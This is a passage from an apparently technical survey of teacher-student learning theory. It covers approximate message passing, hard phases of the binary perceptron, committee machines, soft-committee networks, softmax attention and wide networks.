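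Barbier and colleagues state the iteration for any prior and output channel. For the noiseless binary perceptron, it starts with every $a_i$ and $g^\mu$ at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Predict the teacher's weighted sum on each training example:
$$\omega^\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i x_i^\mu a_i-V g^\mu,\qquad V=\frac1d\sum_i(1-a_i^2).$$
2. Compare each prediction with the label, where $G$ is the standard Gaussian density:
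$$g^\mu\leftarrow\frac{y^\mu\,G(\omega^\mu/\sqrt V)}{\sqrt V\;\Phi(y^\mu\omega^\mu/\sqrt V)}.$$
3. Update the weights:
$$a_i\leftarrow\tanh\!\Big(\lambda a_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_\mu x_i^\mu g^\mu\Big),\qquad \lambda=\frac1d\sum_\mu (g^\mu)^2 .$$

Given the current estimates, the teacher's sum is approximately Gaussian with mean $\omega^\mu$ and variance $V$, so $V$ measures the remaining uncertainty. If $V=0.25$ and the label is +1, then $g=0.11$ when $\omega=1$ and $g=4.75$ when $\omega=-1$. Labels that contradict the prediction therefore dominate the update. In the first iteration, all predictions are zero and $g^\mu=0.798\,y^\mu$, so AMP measures how strongly each input component correlates with the labels.

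The term $-Vg^\mu$ in step 1 removes the influence of label $\mu$ on the prediction for its own example. In the previous iteration, label $\mu$ shifted the bias on weight $i$ by $x_i^\mu g^\mu/\sqrt d$, which moved $a_i$ by about $1-a_i^2$ times that amount. Added up over all the weights, these shifts change the prediction for example $\mu$ by $Vg^\mu$. Without the subtraction, the algorithm would treat this change as independent evidence for the label.

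Each iteration multiplies the table of inputs by a vector twice. With 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples, that takes about three million multiplications.

### State evolution

Let $q^t$ be the overlap between the teacher and AMP's estimate after $t$ iterations. For large $d$, it follows a deterministic recursion called state evolution, which mathematicians have proved for this class of models:

$$\hat q^{\,t}=2\alpha\Psi'(q^{t-1}),\qquad q^t=2\psi'(\hat q^{\,t}).$$

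These are the fixed-point equations of the previous section with a time index added, so running AMP on real data changes the overlap in the same way as iterating those equations from $q=0$. AMP stops at the first stationary point of the replica formula that it reaches as $q$ increases. If that point is the highest maximum of the free-entropy curve, AMP matches the optimal student. If a higher maximum lies at larger $q$, AMP never reaches it.

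In the binary perceptron at 1.4 examples per weight, the recursion gives successive overlaps of 0.51, 0.65 and 0.71 and levels off at 0.79. AMP then mislabels about 15% of new inputs, although the data determine the teacher completely. The recursion reaches $q=1$ only if it starts above about 0.95, so AMP could recover the teacher exactly only from an initial estimate that was already very close to it.

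The lower peak of the free-entropy curve keeps AMP from reaching zero error until the peak disappears at about 1.493 examples per weight. Just below that value, AMP's overlap is about 0.89 and its error is about 10.5%, and just above it the error drops to zero. Physicists had located this point decades earlier, but Barbier and colleagues note that the earlier work gave it no algorithmic meaning.

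For $\alpha$ between 1.245 and 1.493, the problem is in a hard phase, where the data suffice to identify the teacher but AMP fails to find it. A sign perceptron whose weights are either zero or Gaussian has no hard phase. Its free-entropy curve has a single maximum, and AMP reaches the optimal error at every $\alpha$. Two-layer networks can also have hard phases.

### Teachers that hide the sign

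AMP has more trouble when the output is the same for $z$ and $-z$, because it starts at $q=0$, which is then a fixed point, and may never leave. Barbier and colleagues derive a condition under which AMP does no better than guessing. For weights with an average square of one and discrete labels, it is

$$\alpha\sum_y\frac{\left(\int Dz\,(z^2-1)\,P_{\rm out}(y\mid z)\right)^2}{\int Dz\,P_{\rm out}(y\mid z)}<1 .$$

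The factor $z^2-1$ appears because such labels can reveal only the size of the weighted sum. For the symmetric door with equally likely labels, the sum over $y$ is 0.735, so AMP learns nothing until $\alpha=1/0.735\approx1.36$. Above that value, it still needs a small push away from $q=0$, which Barbier and colleagues supply by giving it a slightly wrong output function. It finds the full rule only when there are at least 1.566 examples per weight.

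| Teacher (no label noise) | Data suffice from | AMP succeeds from |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 weights, sign output | 1.245 | 1.493 |
| ±1 weights, symmetric door | 1 | 1.566 |
| Gaussian weights, output $\lvert z\rvert$ | 1 | 1.128 |

The gap is widest when few weights are non-zero. For the output $|z|$, the integral version of the condition gives a threshold of exactly 0.5 examples per weight, however sparse the teacher is. If 5% of the weights are non-zero, 0.05 examples per weight contain enough information, but AMP needs at least ten times as many.

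With the output $\max(0,z)$, AMP succeeds with fewer examples when it uses the labels that equal zero, although these labels do not lower the number of examples needed in principle.

Barbier and colleagues also ran standard software on these problems. Logistic regression, with its regularisation tuned by hand, came very close to the optimal error for the teacher with zero and Gaussian weights. For the binary teacher, it did not reach perfect generalisation anywhere near AMP's threshold, partly because it does not use the fact that the weights are ±1. On the symmetric door, they trained a network with two hidden layers in Keras. Two hidden units can represent the door exactly, one for each boundary, but the network learned the rule only approximately, with considerably more examples and far more iterations than AMP.

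### Whether any fast algorithm can beat AMP

Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that beats AMP in the hard phase, and they tended to conjecture that none exists. The evidence for this is indirect, and nobody has proved it.

In *The Copycat Perceptron*, Catania, Decelle and Seoane (2023) trained binary students by simulated annealing, which searches among weight vectors directly by changing weights at random and accepting harmful changes less often as a temperature falls. Their replica calculation predicts that a single student gets stuck below about 1.56 examples per weight ($\alpha$), because traps with poor generalisation form during cooling before the student can move to the teacher. In simulations with 2,001 weights and 100 teachers for each $\alpha$, a single student failed to find the teacher up to an $\alpha$ of about 1.6.

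Catania and colleagues then trained several students on the same data and added an attraction between their weight vectors. The coupled students found the teacher with fewer examples. The improvement levelled off after a few students, close to AMP's threshold of 1.49. Since this search works very differently from AMP, the agreement suggests that the threshold is a property of the problem and not only of AMP.

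A more general argument uses low-degree polynomials, which are sums of products of a limited number of data entries. In many problems with hidden structure, they succeed and fail at the same points as the best known fast algorithms, and *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) notes that they can reproduce what AMP does. Researchers had therefore conjectured that when the data have a certain symmetry and contain some noise, no fast algorithm can detect a hidden structure that these polynomials cannot.

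*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the standard version of the low-degree conjecture. Mao built random graphs in which every small set of edges looks like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish them from purely random graphs. A test based on the rank of a matrix can tell them apart quickly, even after random noise replaces a small fixed fraction of the edges. Mao's graphs contain a hidden algebraic code that perceptron data lack, so the result provides no faster way to learn a perceptron. But it does mean the failure of low-degree polynomials is weaker evidence of hardness than many had assumed.

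Some hard phases have already turned out to be easy. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, recover a teacher with output $|z|$ from only $d+1$ noiseless examples. For 1,000 weights, that is 1,001 examples, where AMP needs about 1,128. The idea is to recover the lost signs:

1. Any $d+1$ input vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so we can compute coefficients $c_\mu$ with $\sum_\mu c_\mu x^\mu=0$.
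2. The same combination of the teacher's weighted sums must also vanish. Each sum is the label $y^\mu$ times an unknown sign $s_\mu$, so $\sum_\mu s_\mu\,(c_\mu y^\mu)=0$.
3. The products $c_\mu y^\mu$ are known. The LLL algorithm, a method for finding short vectors in lattices, searches for small whole numbers that make their weighted sum vanish, and these are the signs.
4. With the signs known, $d$ linear equations give the weights, up to an overall sign.

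The LLL approach works only when the labels are extremely precise. With 1,001 examples there are about $10^{301}$ possible sign patterns, and the labels need hundreds of digits to distinguish the right one from patterns that almost fit. According to *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), all LLL-based algorithms for statistical problems fail under small amounts of noise. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2019) applies the same approach to linear teachers and to the output $|z|$.

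Song and colleagues study a related teacher whose label is a rapidly oscillating cosine of the weighted sum. Without noise, LLL again needs only $d+1$ examples. But if the noise shrinks no faster than some power of $1/d$, they show that any fast learning algorithm would give a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

The conjecture about AMP can therefore hold only if we exclude algorithms that depend on exact labels. These exceptions do not shrink the binary perceptron's hard phase, because its labels are ±1 and have no further digits for LLL to use. In July 2026, Malatesta and colleagues still wrote that stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change a little, could not find the teacher between 1.25 and 1.49 examples per weight.

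### Isolated solutions and the ones algorithms find

For fitting the training data, rather than finding the teacher, the free entropy prediction is wrong in the opposite direction. It suggests that the binary perceptron should be nearly impossible to train, because typical solutions are isolated, meaning that any other weight vector that fits the data differs in a fixed fraction of its signs. Malatesta and colleagues find that typical weight vectors remain isolated even if the student may make training errors at a penalty of $e^{-\beta}$ each, for every value of $\beta$. They attribute this to the sudden jump in the penalty at the decision boundary. Penalties that grow smoothly enough from zero remove the isolation at positive temperature.

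In practice, however, fast algorithms do find solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) review what others have proved for random labels in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*. One algorithm from the 1990s provably succeeds below 0.005 labels per weight, and a more recent one up to 0.1. Isolation has been proved only for a symmetric version of the perceptron, in which each weighted sum must lie within a fixed distance of zero. In that version, all but a vanishing fraction of the solutions are isolated at every positive $\alpha$. But at small $\alpha$ there is also a rare cluster of solutions that stretches across nearly the whole space, and a fast algorithm can find it.

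Gong and colleagues proved that stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated solutions. A stable algorithm comes close to an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842, and Gong and colleagues leave lowering this bound to zero as an open problem. If the algorithm finds some solution with probability approaching one, its chance of finding an isolated one goes to zero. The proof changes the dataset slightly and shows a non-negligible chance that the region near the old isolated solution no longer contains exactly one solution. A stable algorithm would return almost the same answer for both datasets, so it would sometimes be wrong. The theorem applies to random labels. When a teacher generates the labels and there are more than 1.493 examples per weight, AMP does find an isolated solution, the teacher itself, because the labels carry information about it.

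To study the rare clusters, physicists changed what the replica calculation counts. Malatesta and colleagues take $m$ students, called clones, and require each pair of them to have the same overlap $q_1$. Without training errors, the partition function $Z_m(q_1)$ counts the groups of $m$ solutions that satisfy this requirement, and the free entropy per clone is

$$\phi_m(q_1)=\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{1}{dm}\,\mathbb E\ln Z_m(q_1).$$

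The replica method now copies the whole group $s$ times. Clones in the same group have overlap $q_1$, which the researcher chooses, while clones in different groups have an overlap that the calculation determines. If $\phi_m$ is negative at some $q_1$, almost no dataset has such a group. If $\phi_m$ is positive for $q_1$ close to 1, tightly packed solutions exist, though they are too rare to affect the ordinary free entropy.

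As $\alpha$ grows, a range of overlaps appears in which $\phi_m$ is negative. Two solutions can then be very close together or far apart, but not in between. Mathematicians call this the overlap gap property, and it prevents stable algorithms from finding solutions. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) explains the argument for optimisation problems without a teacher. If one dataset is gradually changed into an independent one and the algorithm is run at each stage, its output starts at one solution and ends at a distant one. Because a stable algorithm's output moves in small steps, its overlap with the first output would have to fall in the forbidden range at some stage. The same review states that the property has far narrower consequences for algorithms when the data contain a planted signal, as they do with a teacher.

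For random labels, Malatesta and colleagues find that the gap opens at about 0.784 labels per weight, slightly below the capacity of 0.83. For a teacher's labels, it opens at about 1.154 examples per weight. Between 1.154 and 1.245, many wrong students still fit the data, but they are all isolated, so even fitting the training set should be hard for stable algorithms. Both values come from a flawed replica-symmetric calculation. Adding clones can only make the requirement harder to meet, so the threshold should never rise with the number of clones $m$, but the calculated threshold rises beyond a certain $m$. Malatesta and colleagues take the lowest value as an upper bound, so the gap may open earlier.

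Simulations agree with this account of which solutions algorithms find. In *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) fixed the number of examples and increased the number of binary weights in a student that saw the teacher's inputs only through random features. As the student grew, typical solutions appeared before dense regions of solutions. Simulated annealing and two other algorithms, tested with teachers of 201 weights, all failed to fit the data until the student was large enough for dense regions to exist. Solutions in these regions also generalised better than the far more numerous isolated ones.

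The 2026 study by Malatesta and colleagues extends the idea to students that make some training errors. It finds that dense regions of such students still exist beyond 1.154 examples per weight, and that the gap opens at a larger $\alpha$ when more errors are allowed. To search for these students, Malatesta and colleagues modify AMP so that each weight's bias includes a growing share of its previous value, which gradually pushes every $a_i$ towards +1 or −1. With random labels and 8,000 weights, this search begins to fail at a larger $\alpha$ when more errors are allowed, roughly in line with the calculation.

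When a teacher provides the labels, the calculation predicts that, at 1.3 examples per weight, clones generalise best at a particular overlap, where they are close together but not nearly identical. At this ratio, which is inside the hard phase, the modified algorithm finds students that generalise well despite a few training errors. None of them is the teacher, so the hard phase remains. Stable algorithms are not expected to find the teacher's weights, which are the only ones that fit every example.

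## Networks with a few hidden units

Every teacher so far has had a single weight vector. A teacher with $K$ hidden units has $K$ of them, and if $K$ stays fixed while $d$ grows, the replica calculation still reduces the problem to a few numbers. But with too few examples, each of the student's hidden units learns only a blend of the teacher's hidden units instead of matching one of them.

The standard example is the committee machine, the majority vote of $K$ sign perceptrons, each of which sees all $d$ inputs:

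$$y=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{w^*_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)\right).$$

Each hidden unit has one vote in both the teacher and the student, so only the teacher's $dK$ first-layer weights are unknown. If $K$ is even, the votes can tie, in which case the label is 0.

The hidden units' votes add up to the same total in any order, so exchanging two of the teacher's weight vectors leaves every label unchanged. No amount of data can therefore distinguish the two versions. A teacher with two hidden units has one other equivalent ordering of its weight vectors, and a teacher with ten has about 3.6 million.

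### The overlap matrix

The student has $K$ weight vectors to compare with the teacher's $K$, so the overlap becomes a $K\times K$ matrix:

$$q_{kl}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_{ik}\,w^*_{il}.$$

The entry $q_{12}$, for example, measures how well the student's first unit aligns with the teacher's second.

The calculation follows the same steps as for the perceptron. One random input now gives each of the $s+1$ copies (the teacher and $s$ students) $K$ weighted sums. These $(s+1)K$ numbers are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps between the hidden units of all the copies. Replica symmetry now means that every pair of copies has the same matrix $q$, whose entries may still differ from one another. For a matched student, the free entropy is

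$$\phi=\operatorname*{extr}_{q,\hat q}\left\{\psi(\hat q)+\alpha\,\Psi(q)-\frac12\operatorname{Tr}(q\hat q)\right\},$$

where the trace is the sum of $q_{kl}\hat q_{kl}$ over all pairs of units. Here $\alpha$ is still $n/d$, and $\phi$ is the free entropy per input component, which is $K$ times the free entropy per weight. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, proved this formula under one technical assumption. They credit the first replica calculation for this network to Holm Schwarze in 1993.

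The functions $\psi$ and $\Psi$ again describe two inference problems, now with $K$ unknowns each. In the first, we infer the $K$ randomly drawn weights attached to one input component from $K$ noisy numbers, $Y=\hat q^{1/2}w^*+z$. If all the entries of $\hat q$ are equal, these numbers depend on the weights only through their sum. In the second, we infer the $K$ weighted sums of a new example from partial knowledge of them and the one label they produce. Both functions contain $K$-dimensional integrals, so solving the equations directly is practical only for small $K$.

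Because the units are interchangeable, Aubin and colleagues look for solutions in which the diagonal entries of $q$ are all equal and the off-diagonal entries are all equal. If the diagonal and off-diagonal values are the same, every student unit aligns equally with every teacher unit, and the solution is unspecialised. If the diagonal value is larger, each student unit aligns most with a different teacher unit, and the solution is specialised. The change from the unspecialised solution to the specialised one is the specialisation transition.

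### Two hidden units

With Gaussian weights and $K=2$, specialisation begins at $\alpha\approx2.04$, or about one example per weight. Below this point, the posterior averages of the student's two weight vectors are the same and point along the sum of the teacher's vectors. The best prediction is then that of a single perceptron. Above it, the two averages separate and the error falls quickly. The overlap grows continuously from its unspecialised value. Aubin and colleagues ran a version of AMP that jointly estimates the $K$ weights attached to each input component. On ten datasets with $d=10{,}000$, its errors and overlaps agreed closely with the calculation.

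This is consistent with the exchange symmetry. A teacher and its twin are always equally probable, so the exact posterior averages of the two units are equal at every $\alpha$. Above the transition, the posterior splits into two mirror-image regions, and the overlap matrix describes one of them. Students drawn from the same region agree about which unit is which. An arbitrarily small amount of extra information about the teacher is enough to select the region, as in the proof for single-layer networks.

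With ±1 weights the teacher can be recovered exactly, so there is also a transition to perfect learning. Aubin and colleagues located the transitions for the committee machine and for the parity machine, whose label is the product of the two hidden signs. The table gives the values of $\alpha=n/d$ at these transitions for two hidden units.

| Teacher | Data suffice for perfect learning | AMP starts to specialise | AMP learns perfectly |
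|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, Gaussian weights | never | 2.04 | never |
| Committee, ±1 weights | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.99 |
| Parity, Gaussian weights | never | 2.48 | never |
| Parity, ±1 weights | 2.00 | 2.49 | 3.03 |

The ±1 teacher contains $2d$ bits, which the student must get from the labels. A committee of two gives the label 0 half of the time and +1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, so a label carries at most 1.5 bits and the student needs $\alpha$ of at least 1.33. It needs 1.54 because it can partly predict the later labels, which therefore carry less information. Parity labels carry at most one bit, so the minimum is $\alpha = 2$. The matched student reaches this minimum and, as with the symmetric door, learns nothing about the teacher below it and recovers the teacher completely above it. The committee and parity problems with ±1 teachers both have a hard phase.

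Specialisation requires a nonlinear hidden layer. If the hidden units are linear, the output depends only on the sum of the $K$ weight vectors, so the data contain no information about how that sum divides among the units. Aubin and colleagues show that the energetic term then depends only on the sum of the entries of $q$. All the entries of $\hat q$ are therefore equal at the extremum, and the network remains unspecialised however many examples it is trained on.

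### Many hidden units

For large $K$ (taken after the limit of large $d$), the central limit theorem removes the $K$-dimensional integrals. Write the diagonal entries of the overlap matrix as $q_d+q_a/K$ and the off-diagonal ones as $q_a/K$. The vote totals of the student and the teacher, divided by $\sqrt K$, are then jointly Gaussian with correlation

$$\gamma=\frac2\pi\left(q_a+\arcsin q_d\right).$$

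The $K$ matching pairs of units contribute the second term. The first term comes from the roughly $K^2$ other pairs, each with a tiny overlap. A Gibbs student errs on a fraction $\arccos(\gamma)/\pi$ of new inputs, as in the perceptron but with $\gamma$ in place of the overlap. (Aubin and colleagues call this quantity the Bayes-optimal error because they measure half the squared error of the posterior average, which for ±1 labels equals the Gibbs student's error rate. A majority vote errs on a fraction $\arccos(\sqrt\gamma)/\pi$.)

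Learning then takes place in two stages. In the first, $n$ is of order $d$, far smaller than the number of weights, $dK$, and only $q_a$ grows while $q_d$ stays at zero. The student learns the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, which has only $d$ components. As $q_a$ approaches 1, $\gamma$ approaches $2/\pi\approx0.64$, and the Gibbs error levels off at 0.28 and the vote's error at about 0.21. The errors level off because the sign of a Gaussian number and the number itself have a correlation of only 0.80, so even a student that knows the sum exactly cannot reproduce the votes of the teacher's hidden units.

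The second stage needs a number of examples proportional to $dK$. A specialised solution appears at 7.17 examples per weight, and its free entropy overtakes that of the unspecialised one at 7.65. At that point, the large-$K$ equations give $q_d\approx0.93$, and the Gibbs error drops from 28% to about 20%. With more data the error decays as $1.25K/\alpha$, reaching 5% at 25 examples per weight. This is twice the Gibbs error of a single perceptron with the same number of examples per weight.

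AMP, however, stays on the plateau. Its state evolution for $q_d$ at large $K$ has the form

$$\frac{q_d^{\,t+1}}{1-q_d^{\,t+1}}=\frac{\alpha}{K}\,g(\gamma)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(q_d^{\,t})^2}}-1\right),$$

where $g$ is a positive function of $\gamma$. For small $q_d$, the bracket is about $q_d^2/2$, so a small amount of specialisation produces an even smaller amount in the next iteration. At ten examples per weight, for instance, $q_d=0.1$ shrinks to about 0.036 and then to about 0.005. More examples do not help as long as $\alpha$ is much smaller than $K^2$. At order $K^2$, corrections that the large-$K$ formula neglects can add a term proportional to $q_d$ itself, which could let AMP escape. Aubin and colleagues left the calculation of that term to future work.

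A committee with 100 hidden units and 10,000 inputs has a million weights. About 7.65 million examples determine the teacher well enough for specialisation, but AMP needs at least on the order of 100 million. Measured in examples per weight, this gap grows with the number of hidden units $K$, whereas the binary perceptron's hard phase is a fixed interval.

If each hidden unit has its own separate set of inputs, exchanging two units changes the output, so the symmetry disappears. Monasson and Zecchina (1995) analysed this tree-shaped committee for large $K$ in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*. They found a smooth learning curve. When there are many examples per weight, the error also decays as 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight. Full connections therefore cause a long plateau in the student's learning, but they no longer affect its error once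 it has specialised.

### Smooth hidden units

Practical networks use smooth or piecewise linear hidden units, and their output is often a real number. In the late 1990s, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik carried out the first replica calculation for a fully connected network of this kind in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*. Each hidden unit computes $g(z)=\operatorname{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped function between −1 and 1, and the output is the sum of the units divided by $\sqrt K$. The student and teacher both have this form, with $K$ large but much smaller than $d$.

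The plateau has the same cause as before. The function $g(z)$ is the sum of a constant, a part proportional to $z$ and a remainder uncorrelated with $z$. An unspecialised student learns the sum of the proportional parts and gets the remainder wrong. For the S-shaped unit, the remainder has a variance of $1/3-1/\pi\approx0.015$. The error on the plateau, defined as half the mean squared difference, is the same, because the student's own remainder adds as much error as the teacher's. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 0.167, so the student on the plateau already approximates the teacher quite well, much better than in the sign committee.

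As with sign units, the specialised solution takes over abruptly and the unspecialised one remains locally stable for every number of examples. But when the student fits its training data perfectly ($\beta\to\infty$), the smooth output makes the error jump to exactly zero at one example per weight. Each label is a real number and gives one equation, so at that point there are as many equations as unknown weights. With sign units and continuous weights, the error never reaches zero.

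Ahr and colleagues also trained networks with 150 inputs and ten hidden units by stochastic gradient descent, on five examples per weight. They could not translate the learning rate into a value of $\beta$, so they eliminated $\beta$ from the theory and plotted generalisation error against training error. For learning rates up to about 2, the plateaus lay close to the predicted curve, some on the specialised part and some on the unspecialised part. At higher rates, the errors could be well above the curve.

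Afanah and Rosenow studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), $g(z)=\max(0,z)$, with widths spanning many orders of magnitude. The usual description in terms of individual overlaps fails when the student has more hidden units than inputs, because there are then more overlaps than weights, so they replaced the overlaps with three sums over all the units. The control parameter of their high-temperature calculation is $\beta n/(dK)$.

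When the teacher has far fewer hidden units than inputs, specialisation begins continuously at $\beta n/(dK)\approx2\pi$. This value hardly depends on whether the student has fewer units than the teacher, the same number, or more units than there are inputs. The plateau error, however, is lower for a wider student. It is $1/4-1/(2\pi)\approx0.09$ when student and teacher have equal width. The predicted error is about half that when the student is much wider than the teacher, because the remainders of the student's many units average out, leaving only the teacher's.

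The transition disappears when the teacher's width is a finite fraction of $d$, and the error falls smoothly instead. When student and teacher both have $d$ hidden units, Afanah and Rosenow find that the error stays at about 0.011 for any amount of data, which they explain by noting that $d$ random weight vectors already span the input space. This figure is doubtful because their error formula drops the squares of the overlaps between student units. A student with $d$ units has about $d^2$ such squares of average size $1/d$, which is too many to neglect. The formula also gives 0.011 for a student identical to the teacher, whose true error is zero. For large amounts of data, Afanah and Rosenow use a separate expansion, which gives an error of $1/(2\alpha)$ with $\alpha=\beta n/(dK)$, whatever the width.

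### Training by loss minimisation

*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) extended the full replica calculation to general hidden units and loss functions. As in the work of Ahr and colleagues, $K$ is large but much smaller than $d$. The student minimises the training loss plus a weight-decay penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. Nwemadji and colleagues describe this minimisation with a Gibbs distribution and let $\beta$ go to infinity.

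This student does not match the teacher, so the calculation needs three $K\times K$ matrices, for the overlaps between student and teacher, between two students, and among the units of a single student. As before, each matrix reduces to a diagonal and an off-diagonal value. The equations now have a memorisation solution as well as the unspecialised and specialised ones. In this solution, which resembles the storage problem, the hidden units of two students trained on the same data align one by one with each other but not with the teacher's.

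Nwemadji and colleagues tested the theory on networks with ten hidden units and 500 inputs, or 5,000 weights. Their main method was Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent and samples the Gibbs distribution if run for long enough. They started some runs from random weights and others near the teacher. For every number of examples tested, runs from at least one of the two starting points gave the error predicted by a solution of the equations, even though the theory assumes large $K$.

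The kind of transition depends on both the hidden unit and the temperature. With the S-shaped unit and squared loss, the student always jumps to the specialised solution. With ReLU it specialises continuously at $\beta=10$, in line with the earlier annealed results, but jumps at large $\beta$, a change that an annealed calculation cannot capture. At large $\beta$ the jump starts from the memorisation solution, in which the student has fitted its data without generalising. For classification with either unit, the specialised solution dominates whenever the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. The 7.65 threshold therefore applies to hidden units with a hard sign, not to committees in general.

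Plain gradient descent from random weights also followed the theory, although it is not guaranteed to find the lowest loss. With $\lambda=0.01$, its error matched that of the memorisation solution when data were scarce. It switched to the specialised solution at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for the S-shaped unit, both later than the calculated transition. The matched student needs only one example per weight when there is no noise. All the runs used $K=10$, so they do not show whether the delay grows with the number of hidden units, as it does for AMP on the sign committee.

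The strength of weight decay also affects the error and the point at which the student specialises. Nwemadji and colleagues added label noise of variance $\Delta=10^{-4}$ and set $\beta=1/\Delta$, so that the student's errors are weighted correctly for the noise. When $\beta\lambda=1$, the penalty is equivalent to the teacher's Gaussian prior, and the student specialises at one example per weight. The error of a single sampled student is then exactly twice the optimal squared error, by the Nishimori identity. Weaker decay raises the error before the transition but does not move the transition. Stronger decay brings the error before the transition closer to the optimum but delays the transition, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the student never specialises.

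### A single attention head

The same method works for an attention head, the component that lets a language model pick out information from a long text. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, studied a task called single-location regression. Each input is a sequence of $L$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_L$, called tokens, with $d$ components each. The label depends on only one of them:

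$$y=\frac{x_{\ell^*}\cdot v^*}{\sqrt d}.$$

The position $\ell^*$ changes from one sequence to the next, and the student has to infer it from a second hidden direction $k^*$. In one version of the task, the relevant token has an extra component along $k^*$. In the other, the relevant token is certain or likely to be the one with the largest scalar product with $k^*$. The parameter $\nu$ sets the strength of the link between $\ell^*$ and $k^*$.

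The student has two weight vectors, $k$ and $v$. It gives each token a score $\chi_\ell=x_\ell\cdot k/\sqrt d$ and a value $z_\ell=x_\ell\cdot v/\sqrt d$, and outputs a weighted sum of the values. In softmax attention, the weight of token $\ell$ is $e^{\chi_\ell}/\sum_m e^{\chi_m}$. Linear attention, a simplification theorists often study, uses the weight $1+\chi_\ell$. Without the constant 1, the gradient of the error with respect to both hidden directions vanishes at a random starting point, so training starts slowly. Exchanging $k$ and $v$ changes the output of a softmax head, so the two vectors have different roles from the start, unlike the hidden units of a committee.

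With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error. Given the tokens and $k^*$, the probability that token $\ell$ is the relevant one is proportional to $e^{c\,x_\ell\cdot k^*/\sqrt d}$, where the constant $c$ depends on the task. The best prediction for squared error is the average of the candidate values weighted by these probabilities. A softmax head with $k=ck^*$ and $v=v^*$ computes this average, but linear attention cannot. When the relevant token is always the one with the largest score, softmax attention makes no error, while the formula of Duranthon and colleagues gives linear attention an error of about 0.43 for three tokens and 0.93 for 100. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

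Part of softmax attention's advantage over linear attention comes from normalisation. Suppose the tokens contain no information about the position ($\nu=0$) and the sequence length is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best a student can do is average the values, which requires dividing by the sequence length. Softmax attention does this automatically and has an error of 0.39, while linear attention has to use the same factor for every length and has an error of 0.50.

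Duranthon and colleagues used the replica method to predict the error of a student that minimises the squared loss plus a weight-decay penalty, for a finite number of examples per dimension $\alpha=n/d$. Each sequence affects the student only through its $L$ scores and $L$ values, so the energetic part of the calculation is a problem with $2L$ unknowns for any $d$. Six numbers describe the trained student, three each for $k$ and $v$: the overlap with the hidden direction, the squared length and a variable related to the curvature of the loss. The derivation assumes replica symmetry and that $k$ has no overlap with $v$ or $v^*$ and $v$ has none with $k^*$.

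Minimising the loss numerically from random starting weights, on problems with $nd = 10^8$, gave errors that agreed closely with the prediction for $L=3$, for softmax and linear attention and for both versions of the task. The loss is not convex, so the minimisation could have stopped at a poor local minimum, but the agreement suggests that it did not, at least with weight decay tuned for the lowest test error. Softmax attention had the lower error in every setting tested. Neither head reaches the matched student's error at finite $\alpha$, though the gap closes for softmax attention as $\alpha$ grows. There is also a hard phase, in which the best known fast algorithm does not achieve the matched student's error.

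## Networks about as wide as their input

The networks of the previous section had far fewer hidden units than inputs. Here the number of hidden units $K$ is a fixed multiple of the input dimension, $K=\gamma d$, so the teacher has $Kd=\gamma d^2$ weights. A student needs a comparable number of examples, and in this section $\alpha$ therefore stands for $n/d^2$. The number of examples per weight is $\alpha/\gamma$. The teacher's output is

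$$y=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}v_i\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w^*_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)+\text{noise},$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that each hidden unit computes. The readout weight $v_i$ sets how strongly unit $i$ affects the output, and the average of $v_i^2$ is 1.

In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová calculated the matched student's error for such a teacher with much less data, when $n$ is proportional to $d$, and found that linear regression on the inputs does just as well. Their simulations suggested that networks do better than linear regression once $n$ is of order $d^2$, but they left the theory of that regime open.

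### Why a few overlaps are not enough

The saddle-point method works for narrow networks because the number of overlaps between the student's and the teacher's units, $K^2$, stays fixed while $d$ grows. When $K$ grows in proportion to $d$, the number of overlaps is of order $d^2$, the same order as the exponent in the replica calculation. A network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units has 11,250 weights and 5,625 student-teacher overlaps, so replacing the weights with overlaps hardly simplifies the problem.

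We can't drop the small overlaps either. Two unrelated weight vectors have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is negligible for one pair. But there are $K^2$ pairs, and the sum of the squared overlaps, divided by the number of units, is about $K/d$. That is 0.5 in the example and doesn't shrink as the network grows. The sum of the cubes does shrink, since it is at most of order $K/d^{3/2}$ per unit, or about 0.04 in the example. So whether the small overlaps matter depends on the power at which they enter, and expanding $\sigma$ separates the powers.

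### Linear, quadratic and higher parts

The Hermite polynomials are $\mathrm{He}_1(z)=z$, $\mathrm{He}_2(z)=z^2-1$, $\mathrm{He}_3(z)=z^3-3z$ and so on. For a standard Gaussian $z$ they are uncorrelated with one another, and we can write

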